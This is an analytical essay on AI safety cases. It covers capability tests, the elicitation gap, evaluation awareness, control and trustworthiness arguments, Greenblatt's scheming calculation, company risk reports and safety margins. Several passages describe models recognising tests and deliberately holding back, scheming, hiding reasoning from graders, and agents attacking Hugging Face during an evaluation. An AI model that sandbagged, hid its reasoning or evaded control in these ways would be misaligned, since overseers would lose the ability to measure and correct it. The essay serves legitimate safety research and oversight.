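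The advice to stop testing when further rounds bring little gain has a related weakness. Small gains show that testers have exhausted one approach, but the jump from 5% to 71% came from a new one. A buffer below *T* would cover a small gap, but a buffer wide enough for the Naptime result would have taken up nearly the whole scale. The reply therefore works best for amateurs who use a model through a company's own interface, and much less well for governments or for models with published weights.

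If the threat is the AI system itself, the developer has to show that *c* is below *T*, because the system might use abilities that no tester found. It might also deliberately hold back during the test. Testers can try to prevent this by training the model on worked examples of the task, which should reveal a hidden ability. Goemans and colleagues think that a scheming model could not resist this training without a sudden and significant jump in capability. But the method requires good examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that none exist for abilities that people don't have, such as finding a type of software flaw that no human has discovered. Tests therefore give the least support to arguments like Google's about stealth.

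### Models that recognise tests

A model that held back only in tests would break the condition that attackers get no more out of it than testers do. It would first have to recognise that it was being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered a few closed questions about where each one came from, and Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for that model. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

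The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike, the company's newest model scored highest among its own models. Anthropic's scores rose the most, but Haiku is its small model and Opus a large one, so size may explain some of the rise.

The mix of transcripts may also have made the task easier. About three quarters of the test transcripts were chats, while 44% of the real ones were longer sessions in which a model worked as an agent, mostly on code. A judge that simply called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60, though the models did far better than that. Li and colleagues also found that 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written them, and they partly corrected for this.

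These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they do so unprompted or whether it affects their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Sonnet 4.5 model, in which the rate of explicit remarks about being in a test rose from 20% to 80% over training. That rate is a lower bound on unprompted recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. On whether recognition affects behaviour, they cite experiments in which researchers altered the parts of a model's internal activity associated with test awareness, and its behaviour on safety-relevant tasks changed.

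None of this shows that models have hidden dangerous skills from testers. To do that, a model would need to recognise the test, have a reason to hold back, and have enough control to do it convincingly. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues judged that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, and they treated the problem as secondary in a safety case about misuse. A developer making the same argument now can't base it on models being unable to recognise a test.

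Li and colleagues' results also show how narrow an inability claim can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on Google's situational awareness challenges, failing most of the tasks. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test transcripts from real ones well above chance. A model can lack the skill to exploit its own settings and still have the kind of awareness that makes test results doubtful.

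### How the argument runs out

A developer has to make a new inability argument for each stronger model, and at some point it will no longer be able to make one. This has begun to happen in biology. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, says that its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. The tests alone are not strong evidence that the risk is high either, because answering questions about viruses is different from being able to make one. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

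The obvious solution is to watch people try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

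| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

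The main result doesn't prove that the models couldn't help, because hardly anyone in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the three core tasks together, the upper end of their estimate is a 2.35-fold increase, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 15%. Whether such a rise would be acceptable depends on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

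The trial's results also depended on how well novices used the models. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

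These results would not justify a strong claim in either direction, and the models in the trial were no longer the newest when the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic also complains that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Google's biological assessment of Gemini 3 Pro had this problem too, because it drew on early results from what appears to be the same trial, in which participants had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

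Google's assessment also shows that a developer can restore an inability argument by redefining the threshold. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off Google's early warning for biological and similar weapons, and the company could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Google then revised its framework to put more weight on expected real-world harm than on capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of laboratory biology questions but did not set off the revised warning. The new definition may well be better, but the absence of a warning partly reflects that change, so it can't count as evidence that the later model was less capable.

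Gemini 3 Pro crossed Google's early warning level for hacking by solving 11 of the company's 12 hardest puzzles, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then moved to a harder test it had prepared, with 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so Google concluded in November 2025 that the model was still below the critical level.

That is better evidence than the old puzzles could give, because a whole attack is closer to the harm than a single step. But with only 13 challenges, even if they were a random sample of similar attacks, a system that could complete one in five would still have about a 5% chance of failing all of them. A test this close to the harm also gives less warning, because a model that begins to pass may already be able to carry out something like the real attack.

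### Stopping or admitting other arguments

A developer that can no longer show that its system lacks a dangerous capability can either stop or make another argument, for example that its safeguards will hold. The strict rule requires it to stop, even in the zone of ambiguity, because it has failed to prove its case whether or not the system is dangerous. Better tests might end such a stop by showing that the system lacks the capability. If the system has the capability, research on safeguards could not end the stop, because the rule doesn't count safeguards. The stop would last until someone changed the rule or removed the capability.

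Companies have chosen to make other arguments. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google accepts the risk from a model below all its capability thresholds because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. Above a threshold, Google may still release the model if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and at the critical levels it supports that judgement with a further safety case.

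Google's framework also takes other companies' models into account, on the reasoning that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if similarly capable ones are already public with few safeguards. This may be true of any single release, but it means that one careless developer can weaken the case for caution at every other company.

The arguments that can replace inability in a safety case are also weaker at present. Buhl and colleagues say that they lack well-established supporting methods and that nobody has stress-tested them in the real world. Developers will need these arguments for more capable systems, when a mistake would probably do more harm. Anyone who accepted only inability arguments because the other evidence was poor will then have to either accept that evidence or support a halt that would continue however good safeguards became.

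## Arguments used once inability can no longer be shown

A developer whose model could do serious harm has to argue that it won't. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the available arguments into four categories, which AISI and others have since built on:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | Capability evaluations that get as much out of the system as anyone else could |
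| Control | The system might cause one if left alone, but the safeguards around it would prevent that | Trials in which people or other models try hard to defeat the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend | Tests that the system cannot tell from real use, and methods that have caught known faults in other models |
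| Deference | AI advisers that deserve at least as much trust as human experts judge the system safe | Correct advice on questions that people can check, and grounds for trusting the advisers on the rest |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more capable.

A control argument doesn't require knowing what aims a model picked up in training. The developer assumes those aims are bad, restricts what the model can reach, monitors what it does and keeps the means to stop it. Much the same reasoning applies to misuse, with a malicious user as the opponent. But the elicitation gap weakens control arguments too, since a trial shows only that the safeguards held against the attackers who took part.

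An argument that a model is trustworthy would still hold if the safeguards failed, but the evidence for it is harder to get, because a model that shares its developers' aims may behave identically to one that has merely recognised the test. Researchers can check their methods by training a model with a hidden fault and asking a separate team to find it. This is useful practice, though a fault that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

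Deference arguments are the furthest from use. Once AI systems do work that people cannot follow, the best judge of a new system may be another AI system. But the developer would have to make a trustworthiness argument about that judge before relying on its judgment.

A developer can combine these arguments. If a model has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy, and the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing against an untrustworthy model, the combined risk is 1%. Neither argument has to be very strong alone, but the second figure has to be the chance that the safeguards fail against a model that is trying to defeat them.

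### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Safety cases for AI have mostly concerned release, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The Indian Express reported that on 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Containment and monitoring would support a control argument, and alignment training would support a trustworthiness argument.

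For alignment, OpenAI advises developers not to reward a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks, to track whether it recognises when it is being tested, and to stop training if that recognition reaches set levels. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. For containment, developers should repeatedly use partly trained versions of the new model to attack their own isolated test environments. For monitoring, they should keep records that nobody can alter and use a live system that automatically pauses a run when it detects dangerous behaviour.

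OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A safety case for a training run also has to rely on prediction, because its evidence comes from earlier models and from what the developer observes during the run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI says the July attack showed why isolation alone is not enough. These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't specify how strong a safety case must be before a training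 run may start.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months estimating how much risk its models pose. The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

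The reasoning behind that rating looks much like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports it with eight claims, several of which fit Clymer and colleagues' categories. One, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, about trustworthiness, is that unnoticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

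Anthropic bases its conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker findings, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They come from experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, details of how the company trained these models, and its alignment tests. Several weak findings can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a fault. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment tests and the reassuring experience with earlier models could both be misleading for the same reason.

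The report also discloses a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, which Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes. For eleven months from May 2025, an internal setting switched off the biological weapons filters and their alert logging on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. This affected about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later ran the exchanges through a classifier, checked by hand the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither its staff nor deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. It raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because other such gaps now seemed more likely.

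Anthropic published its previous report in February 2026, while the filters were off and before anyone at the company knew they were. A control argument about biology written that month could have been carefully reasoned and supported by good test results for the filters, and still have been wrong about a large group of users.

Anthropic also tried something like deference on a small scale. It gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model wide access to internal messages, confidential documents and code, and had it review the misalignment section. The 24-minute review found the section honest and broadly faithful to what the company believes, but called one passage more reassuring than the facts warranted. That criticism is useful because people can check it, but the general endorsement is worth less because Mythos 5 is one of the models the section assesses.

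Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's ratings but criticised how it reached them. METR (2026) examined the February report's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

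METR had much more access for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would help other developers go faster, and promised another report within weeks.

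METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review, based only on the company's report. Such a review can find bad reasoning, but it would not have found the disabled filters.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies probably won't manage to make strong safety cases when they matter most. If AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive work is built within four years, he gives companies less than a 20% chance of making a "high-assurance" case. Such a case would have to show that a company's activities carry less than about a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe over its lifetime.

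Theft is one obstacle. A company would have to protect its model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt doubts that any company could do so in four years.

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Greenblatt thinks scheming is reasonably likely before anyone looks at the evidence. He sees perhaps a 15% chance that the system's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models will all provide favourable evidence. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at about 3%.

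A 3% probability of scheming is odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.25% is odds of 1 to 399. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer therefore needs further evidence that is 399/32, or roughly 12, times as likely to appear if the system is honest as if it is scheming (Greenblatt says 13).

A test would be that strong if honest systems always passed and schemers passed only 8% of the time. If schemers recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever they did, its strength would be 2 to 1. Four such independent tests would together give 16 to 1, which is enough. But a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise the others, so the four may provide little more evidence than one.

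Safeguards can make up the difference instead if they would stop a scheming system at least 11 times in 12. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a competitive company could not afford to reduce risk tenfold through control, and a 25% chance that it could not afford a fourfold reduction.

He also considers using AI to speed up the research. On optimistic assumptions, a year with systems that triple the pace of work and a year with systems that multiply it by ten would add about six years of progress, after allowing for delays. The faster systems would contribute five of those years, but they might be scheming and would need their own safety case.

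### How much depends on the starting probability

The next table shows the factor by which safeguards would have to reduce the risk under different assumptions. It assumes that an uncontrolled schemer would always cause a catastrophe. The top row uses a 20% chance of scheming, which Greenblatt mentions as an illustration. The bottom row uses an assumption four times as optimistic as his favourable case.

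| Probability of scheming after testing | Acceptable risk 0.25% | Acceptable risk 1% | Acceptable risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 times | 20 times | 4 times |
| 3% | 12 times | 3 times | No reduction needed |
| 0.75% | 3 times | No reduction needed | No reduction needed |

Greenblatt thinks a fourfold reduction is more likely feasible than not, and it would be enough in all but three cells. His pessimism about scheming therefore depends heavily on his starting probability and on his limit of 0.25%, which he describes as a guess. He has some sympathy for a limit of 1%.

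Other parts of the argument don't depend on the probability of scheming. A state could steal the weights of a perfectly honest model. The 0.25% has to cover theft and insiders using AI to seize power, as well as scheming. If scheming could take up only half of it, the 12 in the table would become 24.

Two reviewers can agree about the evidence and still reach different decisions because they started from different probabilities. Suppose a test result counts 10 to 1 against scheming. A reviewer who began at a 20% probability of scheming would now put it at 2.4%, and one who began at 2% would put it at 0.2%. If the limit is 0.25%, only the second would approve the system. A risk analysis could report the strength of the test result and let readers supply their own starting probability, but a safety case has to end in a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose which starting probability to use.

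Greenblatt prefers risk analysis mainly because he expects companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case, since waiting for one could take many years and would ruin any company that waited alone. In many such situations, he wouldn't want even a relatively responsible company to wait, because it could use its systems to reduce the danger from others. If a failed safety case changes nothing, the work on it is mostly wasted. A risk estimate could still help a company choose between safeguards, or give governments and the public clear evidence of danger.

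This conclusion could hold even if scheming were much less likely, but it would be doubtful if a regulator could enforce the answer. Greenblatt says that greater optimism about regulation could change his view of which tests are worth developing. OpenAI has since paused some training and held back a model while it worked to meet its own safety standards, so companies sometimes accept delay. But delays of weeks or months are far shorter than the years he has in mind.

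The Risk Reports support part of his case. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of them but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it didn't have to. A company whose release depended on a favourable verdict would have more reason to leave such things out. METR's February review also fits his point that convincing an expert is easier than writing a case others can audit, since METR believed the conclusion but found the written argument inadequate. But "low" is hard to act on because a reader cannot tell whether it means 0.25% or 5%, and those figures lead to very different decisions in the table.

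### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the practice. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

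Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when development begins and revise it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases concern a finished model, and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also test it, for instance against bird strikes, but the tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

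Feakins and colleagues also object to particular papers. They point out that in Goemans and colleagues' hacking template, a claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. The proposal has a poor history in engineering, but having someone argue the other side could still help where developers hold most of the evidence.

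Feakins and colleagues would base the safety case on risk management. Developers would identify hazards, assess and control each one, decide how much risk is acceptable, and keep records as the system changes. This work would start before training. A developer worried about biological weapons might change what the model learns, and one considering a design that hides the model's reasoning would weigh that danger before building it. They also want more attention to how the organisation works, which they think matters more as systems become more capable.

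Feakins and colleagues read Greenblatt's criticism as a version of an old worry about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company wanted to do. Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on gathering evidence, and they answer that a proper safety case does this throughout development. This addresses his complaint about bad habits of thought but not his calculation. Engineers can predict how a design decision will affect an engine, but nobody can yet predict how a training decision will affect a model's aims, so a record of careful decisions might provide evidence far weaker than 12 to 1.

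Their proposals would help more with ordinary failures. A hazard analysis of Anthropic's biological filters would have covered what could switch them off and how anyone would find out. It would have shown that one setting controlled both the filters and their alerts, so nobody would find out if that setting switched them off.

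## What a safety margin requires

A developer that doesn't know exactly how capable its system is, or exactly where danger begins, could stop or add safeguards well before the point where it expects harm. Such a safety margin appeals to people who distrust the arguments above, because it allows for what developers don't know. Engineers and toxicologists have relied on margins for decades, but they had information that AI developers mostly lack. Most importantly, AI developers have no validated capability model.

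### Margins in engineering and toxicology

The simplest margin is the structural safety factor, which is the strength of a part divided by the load on it. A cable that breaks at 300 tonnes and carries 200 has a safety factor of 1.5. Aviation rules generally require an aircraft's structure to survive 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

The factor alone doesn't show how safe the cable is, because real cables and real loads vary. Engineers allow for this with the reliability index:

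index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose a cable's strength averages 300 tonnes with a standard deviation of 30, and its load averages 200 with a standard deviation of 40. The index is 100/50 = 2, and if both are normally distributed, the load will exceed the strength about once in 44 cases. Halving both standard deviations leaves the safety factor at 1.5 but raises the index to 4, and the cable then fails about once in 32,000 cases.

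Toxicologists usually have less evidence to work from. They can't give people rising doses of a pesticide until someone falls ill, so they look for the highest dose that does no visible harm to animals and customarily divide it by 100. This allows a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the limit for people is 0.5.

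Two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. They based it on judgement rather than on measured errors. Later researchers compared it with data on how animals and people absorb and react to chemicals, and regulators can now replace parts of it when they have good data on a substance. Since 1996, US law has also required an extra factor of 10 for pesticides in food, to protect children, unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe.

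A margin of any of these kinds needs four things:

| Requirement | Cable | Chemical in food | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit | Tonnes | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day | Time horizon, mainly for software tasks |
| A level at which harm begins | Breaking strength, from tests on similar cables | Estimated from the highest harmless dose in animals | Unknown |
| The size of the errors | Measured variation in strength and load | First judged, later partly measured | Partly measured for time horizons |
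| A bound on change between checks | Wear is slow, and inspectors can look for it | The chemical stays the same | A trend, but no bound |

### The unit

The time horizon is the most developed candidate for a unit. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to each AI system's results, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person, the system's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

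An hour of time horizon may not represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, whereas a tonne is always the same amount of load. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI has equal steps. He points out that if hours were equal steps, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

Most people therefore compare horizons by multiples, but multiples have a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

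A developer can still set a safety margin. To judge whether a system is below some level, it needs only a scale that ranks systems correctly and some idea of the errors near that level. But a multiple that gave enough protection at one level may not give enough at another. The flat stretch lies well below today's frontier models, and Nguyen and Fithian found the relation close to regular elsewhere, though METR had few long tasks to check this with.

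A time horizon may also measure the wrong ability, which matters more. METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and its tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A horizon on those tasks may be informative about a model's ability to hack, but it is poor evidence about whether the model can help someone grow a virus.

Even within computing, the tasks are skewed towards work that a program can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that AI manages far shorter tasks in those companies' real research than benchmarks imply. METR has begun to test less tidy work. For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged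 none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For a threat that requires good judgement, a software time horizon probably overstates the danger.

Human hours may not last as the unit either. A commenter under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects many of the measures that could replace time horizons to use other units. Zvi mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed one such measure, perplexity, for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during its first stage of training. A developer can calculate it precisely, but would still need to know what level makes a model dangerous.

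### The danger level

Engineers find the strength of a cable by pulling similar ones until they break. Nobody can run an equivalent test for an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows how long a time horizon a system would need before it could, say, disable a power grid or escape its developer's control. Developers rely on expert opinion to set their capability thresholds where they expect danger to begin.

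A danger level also has to specify a success rate. METR usually uses 50%, but an attacker who can try many times without getting caught may need a much lower rate. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies a horizon of about 120 hours for 20% success. That is a long extrapolation, because METR had no tasks over 30 hours when it fitted the curve. Still, moving from 50% to 20% lengthens the horizon tenfold, which is more than many proposed margins would cover.

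### The size of the errors

METR has made the most progress on measuring errors. It randomly redraws its tasks and the models' attempts many times, recalculates the time horizon each time, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This range has typically run from half the estimate to double it, but is wider for recent models because the test set has too few hard tasks.

Using more tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the intervals for recent models significantly narrower.

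The intervals leave out some errors, which METR (2026) has tried to estimate. One comes from uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR estimates the length of tasks that no one completed under timed conditions, and about 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this uncertainty might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the horizons by up to 35%.

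These corrections mostly lower METR's published figures, so a margin based on those figures may be a little more cautious than it looks. The elicitation gap has the opposite effect, and resampling the same test results cannot show how large it is.

### A worked example

In May 2026 METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR considered measurements in that range unstable. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the May interval still illustrates how to calculate a margin.

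Suppose first that the danger level is known and that the developer will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model's true horizon is above it. Errors in time horizons behave more like multiples than like fixed numbers of hours, so the calculation uses the natural logarithms of the errors and assumes that they follow a normal distribution.

1. The logarithms of 55 and 8.5 differ by 1.867. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.867/3.92 = 0.476.
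2. A normal variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean once in 1,000 times. The margin on the logarithmic scale is therefore 3.09 × 0.476 = 1.471.
3. Converting back from logarithms gives e^1.471, or about 4.4.

The danger level must therefore be at least 4.4 times the measured horizon. This figure comes from the engineers' calculation, with the danger level substituted for strength, the measured horizon for load, and a reliability index of 3.09.

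Suppose the danger level is also uncertain, by a factor of 3 either way with 95% confidence. Its standard deviation on a log scale is ln(3)/1.96, or 0.561. As in the reliability index, the two variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.476² + 0.561²) = 0.736. The margin rises to e^(3.09 × 0.736), or about 9.7.

If the best guess for the danger level were 100 hours, the developer would have to act at about 23 hours under the first margin and about 10 under the second. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is about 22 hours, so the model would narrowly pass under the first margin and clearly fail under the second.

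Both margins assume log-normal errors, which nobody has validated, and other assumptions fit the same interval. If the best estimate is 16 hours rather than 22, the interval is lopsided, and its upper half alone implies a margin of 7. Large errors may also be more common than a normal distribution allows, so the next table includes a standard alternative with fatter tails, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, set to the same 95% interval. The last column converts each margin into time by assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months, a rate that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes from press coverage of METR's November update.

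| Assumption | Margin | Equivalent in recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level known, log-normal errors | 4.4 times | 8 months |
| Danger level known, best estimate of 16 hours | 7 times | 10 months |
| Danger level uncertain by a factor of 3, log-normal errors | 9.7 times | 12 months |
| Danger level known, fatter tails | 20 times | 16 months |
| Toxicology's customary factor | 100 times | 24 months |

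METR's interval describes the middle 95% of the errors, but a 1-in-1,000 margin depends on the extremes. Showing with 95% confidence that a margin fails less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, by the usual rule of thumb. Nguyen and Fithian had data on 26 AI systems, many of them closely related.

### Change between checks

The figures in the table account only for uncertainty on the day of the test. If a developer tests every three months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the next system's horizon could be 1.8 times as long by the next test. A margin of 9.7 would then have to be about 17.

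More frequent tests would reduce this. METR says a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and at the recent rate a horizon grows by less than 10% in two weeks. But that rate is an average, and a margin has to cover the largest jump that might happen between two tests.

Forecasts of Mythos Preview's time horizon differed widely. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared earlier models' general capability scores with their time horizons and predicted 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also used other test results but predicted 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval. A developer choosing a margin before testing would have had little reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

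The trend may also change. METR's investigation at Anthropic found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. If horizons grew at twice the recent rate, they would increase by a factor of 3.2 between quarterly tests instead of 1.8, and the margin would have to be about 31 instead of 9.7.

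Well-informed people had expected AI R&D to accelerate less than it did. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Those forecasts are a poor basis for an upper bound, though later ones won't necessarily be too low as well.

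### Margins set by judgement

Supporters of a margin can answer that toxicologists chose and used a round number before they had a validated model, then adjusted it as they learned more. A developer that sets no margin, and acts only when an AI model reaches the expected danger level, has in effect chosen a margin of 1. That is hard to defend when the measurements alone may be wrong by a factor of two or more.

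Testers can also improve a judged margin before anything goes wrong by adding longer tasks, timing more people, and comparing forecasts with results. These steps would reduce the part of the margin that covers measurement errors.

A safety margin may be too small by an unknown amount if the distribution of the errors it must cover is unknown. Toxicologists could find margins that were too small because they had many chemicals to compare and records of workers and patients who had received too much. Most of those overdoses harmed individuals, and regulators could lower the limit afterwards. AI developers have no comparable record of harmless or limited failures from which to learn how close a model can safely come to causing a catastrophe.

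Hacking is the closest to an exception. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators could study what the agents did and compare it with earlier tests. A few such incidents can help developers correct a threshold for ordinary attacks. They are much weaker evidence about an attack on a whole country's infrastructure, and almost no evidence about biological weapons.

Experience could even make a margin set by judgment worse. Suppose a company releases several models that exceed its limit and nothing happens. The danger level may be higher than the company thought, or perhaps no capable attacker has tried yet. The company has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation and raise the limit. If only a catastrophe would show that the limit is too high, nearly all the experience before it will seem to support raising it.

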